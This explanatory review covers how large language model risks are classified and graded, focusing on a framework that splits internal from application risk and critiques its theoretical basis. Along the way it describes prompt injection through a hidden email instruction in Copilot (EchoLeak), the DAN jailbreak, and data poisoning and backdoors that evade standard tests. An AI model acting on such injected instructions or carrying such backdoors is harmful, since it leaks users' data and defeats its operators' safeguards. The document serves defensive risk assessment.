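# Risk classification and grading frameworks for large language models: combining the security of the model with the security of its application

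## What does a risk classification and grading framework do?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write text, such as answers, summaries, translations and computer code. A risk classification and grading framework is a scheme for working out what can go wrong with such a model and how much each problem matters. Classification sorts the risks into kinds, and grading places a risk, a model or a finished product on an ordered scale, often low, medium and high. Governments, AI companies and organisations that buy AI products use these schemes to decide how much testing and protection a product needs.

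Several recent frameworks, the Chinese ones most explicitly, separate risks that arise inside the model from risks that arise when people, attackers or other software interact with it in use. The fullest worked example is *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a team based mainly at Guangzhou University. It sorts 523 cases into these two groups and then grades the kinds of risk found.

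### From model to application

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers collect and clean data, then train a model on it for weeks or months using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside its network and so shape its output for a given input. A second round of training refines the model, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer. The finished model is a very large set of numbers, without a website, user accounts or access to anything.

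In the next stage, developers build a system by combining one or more models with a chat window, access to the web, links to other programs and filters that block harmful requests or answers. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-5. Other companies may then build on that system, so that one firm's customer-service chatbot runs on another firm's AI. An application is any such product or service, together with everything its builder has connected to it.

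The builder of an assistant for office staff, for example, first writes system instructions, a standing text that sets out the assistant's job and what it should refuse. The builder then adds a store of company documents. Software finds the passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Tools let the model's output trigger actions, such as searching a calendar or sending a message, and permissions determine which mailboxes, folders and accounts those tools can reach. The users may be forty trained employees or the general public. A system that plans a series of steps and carries them out through tools with little human direction is called an agent.

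A language model receives the builder's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved documents as ordinary language in one stretch of text. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, trace a family of attacks to this arrangement. Conventional secure software separates commands from data by design, but a language model has no equally firm boundary between text it should obey and text it should only read.

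### Hazard, risk, category and grade

A hazard is an event or activity that could cause harm. Risk combines the likelihood of that harm with its impact, meaning its severity. Bengio and colleagues use this definition, which matches the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for writers of safety standards. A chatbot that answers questions about medicines presents a hazard from its first day. The risk depends on how often its answers are wrong and on what happens to the patients who follow them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add exposure, meaning how many users, documents, tools and outside channels can reach the system.

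A risk framework classifies risks by type and grades them by severity. Some studies do both. *Risks of large language models misalignment* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) groups risks by scope into eight areas and 23 types, and separately describes their severity. Two small cases show why classification and grading need to be separate.

*Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* reports tests of five models on questions about HIV medicines. One chatbot advised a gap of two hours between the drug rilpivirine and an antacid. Clinical guidelines require four, and the shorter gap could make the drug less effective. This error, which the chatbot made without being attacked or tricked, belongs to the category of hallucination, meaning false or misleading information that a model presents as fact.

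Risks in the same category can receive different grades. Jia and colleagues grade factual hallucination high for serious errors in medicine, finance or law, medium for a wrong technical parameter, and low for a wrong historical date. They also scored a real case in which a search engine's chatbot answered ten questions on each of 50 common prescription drugs. They rated the risk high, partly because any patient can encounter the errors and few can recognise them.

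*EchoLeak* (2025) documents a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's mail and files. An outsider could hide an instruction in an email and get the assistant to disclose internal information, without the recipient clicking on anything. The flaw falls under prompt injection, an attack in which a model takes someone else's text as an instruction. Microsoft and the US government's vulnerability database described the same kind of flaw but graded it differently. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10, "critical", and the database scored it 7.5, "high", according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft has since fixed the flaw and reported no known use of it against customers.

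Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025) list further attacks on language models in *Safety at Scale*. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get past the safeguards and obtain harmful content. Jailbreaks overlap with prompt injection, which also includes attempts to steal data or misuse an application's tools. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data so that the model learns behaviour the attacker wants. A backdoor is a special case of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears, so it can pass the standard tests despite the fault.

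The invented dose is an internal risk, one that arises from the model's own design, data or behaviour. The hidden instruction is an application risk, one that arises when users, attackers or other software interact with the model in use. Authors define application risk differently, and Jia and colleagues themselves use two definitions. Their theoretical discussion includes mistaken use and changes in the surroundings, but the working definition they used to sort cases requires a deliberate attack. If a nurse in good faith gives a chatbot a job it cannot do, that is an application risk only under the wider definition. Data poisoning is also hard to classify. The damage is in the model's weights, but Jia and colleagues count it as an application risk because an outsider caused it.

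### One Chinese word for safety and security

Much of the work on two-sided frameworks is in Chinese, and the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes the two using Bloomfield and Rushby's definitions, in which safety concerns harm that a system does to its environment and security concerns harm that the environment does to the system. By these definitions, wrong drug advice is a safety problem and the hidden email instruction is a security problem. A security problem can become a safety problem, as when a cyberattack on a medical device changes the dose it delivers.

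Suppose the makers of a self-driving car argue that they have dealt with every dangerous situation they identified. An attacker who installs a false software update could invalidate that argument. Zhao worries that reviewers who use the one word *anquan* for both problems may check the list of dangerous situations and never ask for evidence about the update system. Zhao proposes that engineers and academics write *anbao* for security, but would leave the official names of laws and standards unchanged.

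English texts translate the Chinese word *anquan* as both "safety" and "security". Jia and colleagues use *anquan* for both of their dimensions, but their English abstract calls one "internal safety" and the other "application security". The *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* from TC260, China's standards committee for cybersecurity, has "safety" in its English title and "security" in its principles. Translations of *fenji*, the word for grading, are also inconsistent. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a study of AI policy texts, translates it as "classification", so an English reader can mistake a rule about severity for a rule about types.

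### What a grade decides

Regulators attach legal duties to grades, as the European Union's AI Act does. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services adopted the principle of regulating by category and grade. Developers of the most capable models use grades in their own release decisions. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. These companies typically promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability.

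Organisations that buy or operate AI products are concerned more narrowly with whether a given model suits a given job. In *Research on large model security risk assessment system based on business scenarios*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an assessment around the role a model plays in a business process and tried it in the electricity industry. Security teams usually have more flaws than they have time to fix, and scores like Copilot's help them decide which to fix first.

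Jia and colleagues spell out what each grade should trigger. For two of their groups of risk, the recommendations are these:

| Grade | Unreliable answers | Attacks through the model's input |
|---|---|---|
| High | Medicine, courts: compulsory real-time checks against an authoritative source | Applications that can carry out real operations: several layers of defence, including monitoring for unusual behaviour and strict limits on permissions |
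| Medium | News, information search: references to sources and a confidence rating | Applications open to the public: software that looks for hidden malicious intent |
| Low | Creative writing: the same safeguards, as an option | Internal tools: basic rules and keyword filters |

The paper proposes these steps but reports no trial of them. They are meant to keep safeguards in proportion to the risk. For example, checking every sentence against a medical reference work would severely limit a tool for writing stories and protect almost nobody.

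A reader of any grade also needs to know whether the grader counted the safeguards. Unmitigated risk is the risk without safeguards, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. (Risk managers often call unmitigated risk "inherent", but some authors use that word for internal risk.) An office assistant that can send email might be graded high risk on its own and medium risk once a person has to approve each message. The unmitigated grade shows how much protection the application needs, and the residual grade shows whether it has enough. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang include safeguards in their proposed score, which has five factors: the maturity of the defences, exposure, ease of attack, impact and how well the organisation could reconstruct an incident.

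A residual grade is only as reliable as the evidence that the safeguards work. *EchoLeak* describes an attack that succeeded against Copilot even though the assistant had a filter for detecting prompt injection, a second filter on its output and limits on where its interface could load content from. An assessor who had checked only that these three defences existed would have graded the assistant's risk too low.

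### One model, several levels of danger

The central difficulty for all such frameworks is that a model's risk varies with its application. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in a sealed-off chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. A jailbreak that produces objectionable text in a chatbot without tools can cause a connected agent to delete a file or make an unauthorised payment.

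One rough ranking of deployments gives medium priority to a public chatbot without tools, even though many people can reach it. An assistant that searches a company's private documents gets high priority, and so does an agent that handles email, calendars and web pages. Risk is most urgent where an application combines text from strangers, private data and the ability to act. The ranking is a starting point, since the sensitivity of the field and the quality of the controls can move an application up or down.

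An assessor also cannot determine a system's risk by inspecting its components one at a time. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* observes that each component in the Copilot case looked legitimate in isolation. The danger came from combining two things an assistant is supposed to do: receive mail and retrieve documents that its user may see.

Even without tools, a model's safety depends on the task. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the medical evidence, cites a 2026 study in which several models answered 25 patients' questions about haemorrhoids and none gave directly harmful advice. Results were worse in the HIV tests. The comparison is loose because the questions differed and the models may have too, but it fits the review's conclusion that people should judge safety task by task.

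A developer's update to a model can also make a company's tests of its application out of date, however thorough they were. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang want every security evaluation to have a version number because a new model or reworded instructions can change how the application behaves even if its code stays the same. A grade applies to a particular model in a particular application, and someone has to review it when either changes.

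## What does sociotechnical systems theory contribute?

A sociotechnical system is a technology and the people, organisations and rules around it, studied as a whole. The idea comes from research in British coal mines around 1950. Jia and colleagues combine it with a German sociologist's theory of how social systems sustain themselves, and with a distinction from safety science between preventing failures and keeping work going. They derive their split between internal and application risk from these three theories. None of the three was developed for language models, so the derivation depends on how well each applies to them.

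### Coal, machines and work groups

In 1949 Britain's newly nationalised coal industry was adding machinery without a matching rise in output. Absenteeism averaged 20 per cent, and miners were leaving for factory jobs. *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) describes an exception that Ken Bamforth found when he returned to his old colliery in South Yorkshire. Bamforth was a former miner training as a researcher at the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on work and groups. At the colliery, groups of men swapped tasks and shifts among themselves with little supervision. They had few accidents and absences, and they produced a lot of coal.

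In the conventional parts of the pit, mechanisation had brought long coal faces, large workforces and a separate task for each man, with supervisors coordinating the work. Engineers generally assumed that the machinery required this arrangement. The self-managing groups also used machinery, but they had revived a way of organising themselves from before mechanisation. But their seam was unusual, so comparing them with the conventional parts of the pit could not separate the effect of the groups from that of the geology.

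A fairer comparison comes from Durham, where groups of 40 to 50 men worked long coal faces under the ordinary longwall system but shared out the jobs themselves. Their output was 25 per cent higher than that of a comparison face, at lower cost and with half the accidents, sickness and absence. Trist says the two faces differed only in how the work was organised, although a more detailed account of the longwall comparisons by Trist and co-workers mentions minor differences in the seam and the amount of stone. There were too few coal faces to give a general figure, but the result is evidence against the belief that the equipment alone determined output and safety.

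Trist, Higgin and colleagues, who reported on the Durham pits, trace the practice of treating a production unit as a sociotechnical system to the first mining study, which Trist and Bamforth published in 1951. Their collaborator Fred Emery later turned it into a rule called joint optimisation. Machines obey the laws of nature and people have purposes, but neither can produce coal without the other. An organisation that perfects the machinery first and then fits people around it, or the reverse, performs worse overall than it could have, because the best design for each depends on the design of the other.

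### Decisions and self-producing systems

In *Risk*, the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann argues that a risk exists where someone's decision may have unexpected and harmful results that others can attribute to the person who decided. He calls a possible loss a danger when people attribute it to something external, such as a storm. One party's risk can therefore be another party's danger. For example, a hospital takes a risk when it installs a medication chatbot, while a patient who had no say in the purchase and follows the chatbot's wrong advice faces a danger.

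This draws on Luhmann's general theory of social systems, in which a system such as the law consists of communications, and people belong to its surroundings. A court ruling refers to earlier rulings and can be referred to by later ones, so the law produces more law from existing law. Luhmann called this self-production, or autopoiesis, a term that the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had coined for living things. Outside events can disturb such a system but cannot control it. For example, a newspaper scandal may prompt a lawsuit, but only legal procedure settles what is lawful. Luhmann used the term "structural coupling" for a lasting mutual dependence between a system and something in its surroundings.

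### Preventing failure and supporting success

The third theory comes from Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) applies it to health care. Under Safety-I, safety means that as few things as possible go wrong. After an accident, investigators look for the machine, procedure, worker or department that failed, then fix it or put a barrier around it. They assume that they can study the system by dividing it into parts, and that each part either works or fails.

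Under Safety-II, safety means that as many things as possible go right while conditions vary. If a procedure fails once in 10,000 times, a Safety-I investigator studies the one failure, while a Safety-II investigator also studies the 9,999 successes and usually finds that staff adjusted their work to the circumstances. Emergency department staff, for example, don't have time to read and apply a fifty-page guideline for every patient with a headache, so they take sensible short cuts. Such adjustments account for most successes and some failures.

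Hollnagel and colleagues consider it valid to assume that a technical component either works or fails, but not to assume this of a sociotechnical system. They present Safety-I and Safety-II as complementary and expect managers to keep using Safety-I for the many simple cases.

### From three theories to two dimensions

Jia and colleagues criticize existing research for rarely connecting two lines of work. Some researchers trace risks to technical causes in the data, the algorithm or the model, while others study the harm to fairness, social groups and culture. As a result, nobody can follow a risk from its technical cause to its social effect.

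Their first premise, from sociotechnical theory, is that risk comes from continuing interaction between a technical part (algorithms and data) and a social part (users and organisations). They credit this to Kate Crawford's *The Atlas of AI* and cite neither Trist nor Emery. Their second premise, from Luhmann, is that any complex system maintains itself through self-production and marks itself off from its surroundings, and that risk accompanies the decisions it makes in doing so. Risk can then arise inside the system or at its boundary with its surroundings.

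They argue that a language model keeps rebuilding its own knowledge and abilities internally through training, fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) and alignment (training towards the behaviour people want). Biased data, uncertain algorithms and conflicts between training aims make internal risks, such as hallucination and bias, an inevitable by-product of this process.

At its boundary, the model has to exchange text with users, other programs and sources of information. Jia and colleagues call this exchange structural coupling. The application risks are that outsiders can use a prompt or a programming interface to trigger, exploit or enlarge the model's internal weaknesses.

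The last step assigns a style of management to each kind of risk. Internal risk calls for Safety-II, which aims to cope with varied conditions, because nobody can remove all the uncertainty inside a complex model. Application risk comes from an outside party who acts on the model, so it calls for Safety-I, which relies on barriers and on recognizing known threats. Jia and colleagues compare the two dimensions to a body's constitution and its immunity. The comparison is apt, but it complicates their scheme, because immunity is also a property of the body, just as a model's resistance to a hidden instruction depends partly on its training.

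### Does the derivation hold?

Self-production is a poor description of a language model. Maturana and Varela contrasted living things, which make their own parts, with machines such as cars, whose parts come from outside processes. Engineers choose a model's training data, set the training objective, run the software that adjusts the weights and decide when to stop. Developers do use the output of some models to train others, which is a little closer to Luhmann's account, but engineers still select the output and start the run. Hallucination is still real, and the evidence for it comes from tests of models, such as those on HIV medicines, and does not depend on the theory of autopoiesis.

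Luhmann's theory fits the developer better than the model, because a company's decisions build on its earlier ones and it responds to outside events by its own procedures. An assessor applying the theory would draw the boundary around the company, and "internal" causes would include a rushed release date or a cut in the testing budget. The distinction between risk and danger would also cut across the two dimensions. The office assistant that obeyed an instruction hidden in an email was attacked from outside, but its builder had decided to let it read strangers' mail alongside company documents. In Luhmann's terms, the builder took a risk, as the hospital did with its chatbot.

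The step from the first premise to the second has a less visible problem. Sociotechnical theory distinguishes the technical from the social but counts both as parts of the system, so Trist's miners belong to it as much as the coal-cutting machine does. Jia and colleagues move from this distinction to one between inside and outside, placing the model inside and the users outside, which turns the social half of the system into its surroundings. Their working definition also requires a deliberate attack, so the well-meaning nurse and the hospital's purchasing department, the kind of people the coal studies were about, have no clear place in either dimension.

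Joint optimisation allows the technical and social sides of a workplace to be studied separately, but requires their remedies to be chosen together. Emery listed eight features of the technical side, including the level of mechanisation, and drew up a separate account of the social side, covering job roles, pay and supervision. An LLM office assistant may get a lower risk grade because a person approves each message. If that person has to approve three hundred messages a day on top of another job, many will go out unread and the lower grade will be wrong. The safeguard works only if someone designs the approver's job along with the software.

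Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the two sides influence each other. Their account of application risk depends on this interaction, since outsiders exploit weaknesses already in the model. But they recommend separate programmes for the inside and the outside, with no step for checking how a measure in one affects the other.

### The trouble with the Safety-I and Safety-II pairing

The pairing with Hollnagel's two approaches is the weakest part of the argument. Jia and colleagues describe Safety-I as a way to block known threats from outside, whereas Hollnagel and colleagues describe it mainly as a search for failed parts within the system. A chatbot that repeatedly gives the wrong interval between two drugs is close to a textbook case for Safety-I in this second sense, because it has a known fault in a technical component, which someone can find and fix.

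Safety-II also changes meaning. For Hollnagel, the flexibility comes from people, who notice that conditions have changed and adapt, whereas Jia and colleagues treat it as robustness in the model. A robust model may give good answers to unusual questions, but it will not detect, as a nurse might, that a ward is short of staff this evening and that nobody is checking the model's answers.

The paper's practical advice does not follow the pairing either. For internal risks, it recommends compulsory checks against authoritative sources, correction of biased data and audits of the model's output, all of which find errors or put barriers around them. Its recommendations for attacks include defences that learn, monitoring for unusual behaviour and emergency plans. These are sensible choices because attackers change their methods, so a list of known threats soon goes out of date. However, they are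 closer to Safety-II than to the approach the theory assigned to attacks.

Some safety engineers reject Hollnagel's distinction. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, objects that Hollnagel's Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. A later paper of the same name, *Safety III* (2026), describes Safety-II as the opposite of the systems engineering approach. It cites cancer radiotherapy as a field where engineers have begun to apply modern methods to the whole treatment, including diagnosis, planning and procedures as well as the radiation machine. Leveson's technique for this kind of work is STPA, a hazard analysis that starts from how a whole system controls its parts.

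Hollnagel and colleagues, in turn, list Leveson's accident model among those that still reason backwards from a bad outcome to its causes, even though Hollnagel and Leveson had edited a book on resilience together in 2006. The dispute is awkward for Jia and colleagues because they present Safety-I and Safety-II as part of a systems view of safety, while Leveson, a leading systems-safety engineer, does not accept Safety-I as a description of the field.

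### Theory as a guide to looking

The best defence of the researchers' classification is that it can be useful without following from a theory. Doctors separate inherited diseases from infections because the two lead to different questions and treatments, even though inherited traits affect who falls ill from an infection. Similarly, an engineer who sees a wrong dosing interval will look at the training data and at how the product checks its answers, while one who sees a hidden instruction in an email will look at permissions and filters. Luhmann's theory may simply have prompted the researchers to examine a system's boundary as well as its interior, and the coal studies may have prompted them to consider people as well as machines.

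This reply seems right, but it supports a weaker claim than the one Jia and colleagues make. They call the theories a unified foundation and expect the resulting framework to accommodate risks that have not yet appeared. A guide to looking for risks offers no such assurance, and its value depends on whether assessors who use it notice more, or agree more often, than those who do not. The 523 cases cannot settle this. The researchers chose the two headings before assigning the groups of cases to them, so it is unsurprising that every group fit.

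### Layers in place of sides

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, draws on the same tradition to propose a different scheme, which tests AI systems at three layers. Capability tests examine what a system and its components produce in isolation. Human interaction tests examine what happens when people use the system. Systemic impact tests examine its effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment. For false information, a tester would ask in turn how often the system produces it, whether readers believe it, and whether it reduces trust in the news.

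Trist had also called for study at three levels: the work group with its equipment, the whole organisation, and the wider society. His lowest level includes people, whereas Weidinger's lowest layer covers only the technology.

The main advantage of the layers over two sides is that they cover good-faith use. If a nurse relies on a chatbot for a job it cannot do, that risk belongs to the second layer, whether or not an attacker is involved. However, the layers do not sort risks into kinds. The same risk appears in all three, so an organisation that needs a register with one entry per risk still has to find its categories elsewhere. The upper layers are also slow and hard to test. If trust in news falls over five years, a researcher will struggle to tell how much of the fall any one chatbot caused.

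Later work suggests how much that difficulty matters. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), Maribeth Rauh, Weidinger and others reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations and found that most still centred on the model and took little account of the context around it, which the scheme had identified as something to test.

### Causes that a technical list leaves out

In practice, the theory most clearly affects which causes an assessor checks. Trist describes an American coal mine where, in the 1970s, a self-managing section improved both productivity and safety, and the mine opened a second one. Some inexperienced recruits won places in it, at the top rate of pay, after more experienced men withdrew their bids at the last moment. Resentment over this split the union, and the attempt to extend the method to the whole mine failed. An assessor could not have predicted the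 failure from the equipment or the way the groups worked.

Jia and colleagues ask assessors to work through ten headings for each case. Five are technical: the model's architecture, its training, how it generates answers, the software around it and its built-in safeguards. The other five are social, and the questions in the last column below apply them to an imagined hospital chatbot for medicines.

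| Social heading | What the assessor examines | A question for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Setting of use | How sensitive the field is, and whether the task suits the model | Do staff ask about doses when the hospital bought it to write leaflets? |
| Users | How people word requests, what they wrongly believe about the tool, attacks, feedback | Can a nurse report a wrong answer in under a minute? |
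| Responsibility | Risk management and the division of duties inside the organisation | Who has to act on that report? |
| Regulation | Whether existing laws and standards fit the product | Does the law on medical devices cover it? |
| Wider society | Jobs, public trust, cultural conflict | Has the hospital cut the pharmacists who used to catch errors? |

These headings therefore reflect the social theory better than the two dimensions do. A case counts as internal or application risk depending on what triggered it, but the assessor still has to record the setting, the users and the organisation. Luhmann's work suggests also asking who made the decision that created the risk and whether the people exposed to it had any say, but the form has no separate entry for this.

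A worked example in Jia and colleagues' paper shows what the extra headings add. It concerns "DAN", short for "do anything now", a role-play text that users typed into ChatGPT to get round its restrictions. On the technical side, the assessors recorded that the training had included too few examples of such attacks, and that the aims of following instructions and staying safe could conflict. On the social side, they recorded that enthusiasts shared the text online and kept improving it, that the developer had tested too little against attack before release, and that it repaired the flaw through updates without publishing the details. A filter that looks for the word "DAN" deals with one version of the text but does not stop people from writing new ones.

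## How are the risk categories built?

Anyone building a risk classification has to choose where the categories come from, which feature of a risk to sort by, and how many labels one risk can have. These choices determine which cases are grouped together, and therefore which cases get the same remedy.

### Theory first or cases first

Designers can build risk categories top-down, by starting from a theory or an older scheme and fitting cases to it, or bottom-up, by gathering cases, grouping similar ones and then naming the groups. A top-down scheme can include harms that nobody has seen yet, but it may have no category for something the theory overlooks. Bottom-up categories fit the collected cases, so they miss harms that are absent from those cases.

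The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes two classifications that researchers built from real incidents. Li and colleagues analysed 499 publicly reported failures of generative AI and sorted them by the type of harm, how it came about and who suffered it. Stanley and Lettie, at the American research organisation MITRE, built theirs from 135 incidents involving chatbots.

Risk categories can also be built from existing policies. For *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024) read eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China line by line, along with 16 policies from nine AI developers. They recorded every risk named in the policies and merged those that differed only in wording. For example, OpenAI prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a professional, and Google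 prohibited the unlicensed practice of professions with its Gemma models. The team treated the overlap as one risk, but kept accounting and government services as separate types because only Google's policy named them. They ended up with 314 specific types, which they grouped into 45 categories, then 16, then four: system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks. They did all of this without language models because a model might make something up.

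The categories reflect the kind of document the team chose. The team wanted lists of prohibited uses, so it left out guidelines that discuss hallucination or bias only in general terms. A chatbot's wrong advice about a drug is therefore classed as a restricted use, "advice in heavily regulated industries", rather than as a fault in the model. Some categories also reflect one country's politics. "Subverting state power" appears because Chinese regulators want companies to prevent it, which Zeng and colleagues say amounts to censorship. A category for harm to workers comes from a US executive order, and none of the company policies mentioned it. The categories suit a test of whether a model will go along with uses that laws and company policies restrict, and *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) turned the 314 types into such a test.

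Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) mixed the two approaches in *The AI Risk Repository*. Their database, which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain, has grown from about 770 risks in August 2024 to 1,725, extracted from 74 earlier frameworks. To organise it, they picked a good existing scheme, tried to file a sample of the risks under it, changed the headings to accommodate those that did not fit, and tried again.

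To classify the causes of risks, Slattery and colleagues started with a 2016 scheme by Roman Yampolskiy. It sorts dangerous AI systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment, and whether the cause was external or internal to the system. Jia and colleagues built their two dimensions on a distinction close to the second one. Over three rounds of sorting risks and revising the scheme, Slattery and colleagues kept the distinction about timing but replaced the one between external and internal causes with two others: whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, and whether the outcome was intended.

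Splitting the question captures distinctions that a simple choice between inside and outside leaves out. For example, the well-meaning nurse is hard to place in the two dimensions of Jia and colleagues, but Slattery's team can simply classify the case as human and unintentional.

### Cause, harm or component

The frameworks in the MIT collection either explained how risks arise or listed the harms. Slattery and colleagues could not combine them into one scheme, because readers can infer little about the harm from a broad cause such as human error, and cannot identify the cause from a heading such as "misinformation". They therefore built a second taxonomy for harms. They started from a 2022 list of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and others, and extended it to cover attacks on AI systems, failures of the systems themselves and competition between developers, which did not fit well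 in the original list.

The finished version has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. These divide into 24 subdomains. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* gives short public definitions of them. The subdomains help when frameworks use the same word differently. One framework may use "privacy" to mean keeping a model from leaking its training data, while another may use it to mean freedom from government surveillance.

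An engineer repairing a fault needs to know which part of the system to examine. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts risks by component. It places 12 risks and 44 narrower topics across four modules: the input, where requests arrive; the language model and its training data; the toolchain, meaning the software, hardware and outside tools around the model; and the output, where a safeguard checks the answer.

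In the scheme's example, a privacy leak can arise in three of the four modules. The cause may be a hostile request, a model that has memorised personal data, or a bug in a tool. ChatGPT, for instance, once exposed users' chat histories through a flaw in an open-source software library. Each cause needs a different fix: a defence against hostile requests, training that protects privacy, or a software patch. The scheme dates from January 2024 and assumes a system that takes in text and returns an answer. It fits agents less well, because an agent's output repeatedly becomes its next input.

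The two opening cases were the wrong interval between an HIV drug and an antacid, and the instruction hidden in an email to a Copilot user. They would probably be classified as follows.

| Scheme | Wrong drug interval | Hidden email instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues, causes | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Human, intentional, after deployment |
| Slattery and colleagues, harms | False or misleading information | Security vulnerabilities and attacks |
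| Cui and colleagues | Language model and output | Input |
| Zeng and colleagues | Advice in heavily regulated industries | Breach of confidentiality |
| Jia and colleagues | Factual hallucination | Indirect prompt manipulation |

All five rows separate the two cases, so the choice of scheme matters little for such clear examples. It matters more for poisoned training data, where the fault and the person responsible are in different places.

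### One tree or several labels

A tree gives each risk a single place. Zeng and colleagues put each specific type of risk in one of 45 groups and each of those groups in one of 16 broader ones, with further levels above. Jia and colleagues' tree has two dimensions, nine categories and 28 types. Trees suit an organisation that keeps a risk register, because each risk is counted only once and each entry can have one owner. But the first split limits where each risk can go. A team responsible only for the internal branch, for example, will not find data poisoning there.

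Separate labels avoid this. Each of the three causal questions in the MIT taxonomy has three possible answers, which makes 27 combinations, and the 24 subdomains raise that to 648. Poisoned data can be labelled as human, intentional, before deployment and a security attack. But coders have to answer more questions, and some answers are uninformative. Every causal question has an "other" option, which coders chose 21 per cent of the time when classifying who caused the risk. It covers both risks with a vague source and risks that came from people and AI acting together. The second group is the useful one for studying how the inside and outside of a system combine, but the label doesn't separate it from the first.

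The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms from AI, takes separate labels further. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, designed it so that different groups could apply their own classifications to the same incidents. A group concerned with fairness, for example, could add fairness labels and combine them with other groups' labels. In 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, the two main classifications were one for harms, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and one for the goals, methods and failures of the AI system. Labelling is slow, and only 188 incidents had labels of the second kind.

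### From 219 papers to a card

Jia and colleagues took cases from this database, but they began with research papers. They searched three literature databases with English terms such as "LLM", "risk", "attack" and "vulnerability", focusing on highly cited papers from 2020 to 2025 at computer science conferences. This left 219 works: 121 conference papers, 48 journal articles, 32 preprints and 18 technical reports. The team coded each one for technical causes of risk and for social conditions that reduce or worsen it, counted how often these came up, and clustered them to form the ten technical and social headings.

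The cases themselves came from the papers, the AI Incident Database and other public reports. Each got a "risk label card", a form with the same fields every time, so that nobody could forget to ask about, say, regulation. The published sample is the card for "DAN", the role-play text that got round ChatGPT's restrictions. These are some of its entries:

| Field | Entry for "DAN" |
|---|---|
| Number | RC-20230415-007 |
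| Dimension | Application |
| Trigger | A role instruction typed into the ordinary ChatGPT window, with no technical skill |
| Reach | Any user; the method spreads quickly on social media |
| Difficulty of detection | Obvious keywords are easy to find; variants are hard to catch automatically, though human reviewers can find them |
| Difficulty of prevention | Needs better detection rules, handling of context and safety training together |
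| How the model generates answers | Safety checks have low priority during writing; role play passes as harmless fiction |
| Surrounding software | A user's instructions can override the system's |
| Regulation | Existing law does not clearly cover the act |

The sample has entries under nine of the ten headings and omits the model's architecture. This is understandable for a company's closed model, since outsiders rarely know much about its architecture.

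### Six models and three experts

Filling in hundreds of such cards by hand would take a long time, so Jia and colleagues had six language models write the first drafts. They chose the models, which included DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, by their rankings on public leaderboards. Each model received a template with a few worked examples and wrote about the same case under four headings: the risk, its cause, its effects and how to control it.

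Software then measured how far the six drafts agreed. It turned each text into a vector, a long list of numbers that stands for its meaning, and compared the directions in which the vectors point. For two vectors *a* and *b* the measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common. The draft with the highest agreement score became the proposed entry. If the score fell below a set threshold, the software marked the card for review.

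Three experts, each with more than two years' experience in AI safety or the ethics of algorithms, reviewed the marked cards independently. They had to give reasons and trace the key facts to their source when they disagreed. Two other experts settled the few remaining cases. Experts could add to the ten headings on the spot if they found something the headings could not describe.

The arrangement saves the experts' time for disputed cards, but answers can be worded similarly and still be wrong. A comparison of vectors may barely separate "take the antacid two hours apart" from "take the antacid four hours apart." The six models have also probably learned from much of the same text, so they can make the same mistake, in which case the card shows high agreement and no expert sees it. Jia and colleagues do not report the threshold or the number of cards that fell below it, and either figure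 would help a reader judge how much the experts checked.

After filtering, 523 high-confidence cards remained, covering cases from January 2021 to December 2024. The number of dropped cards is not reported. If they were the ambiguous ones, which seems likely, the categories will seem more clearly separated on the remaining cards than they would on new incidents.

### Twenty-eight groups, nine categories

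The same combination of models and experts then compared the cards' descriptions and triggers and found 28 groups of similar cases. Jia and colleagues looked for what the cases in each group had in common. They classified the groups whose cases had a cause within the model and involved no outside malice as internal risks (255 cases), and those whose cases involved a deliberate act by an outsider as application risks (268 cases). A further round of grouping produced nine categories.

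| Dimension | Category | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Hallucination | Factual errors; contradictions |
| Internal | Bias and discrimination | Systematic bias; stereotypes; loaded wording |
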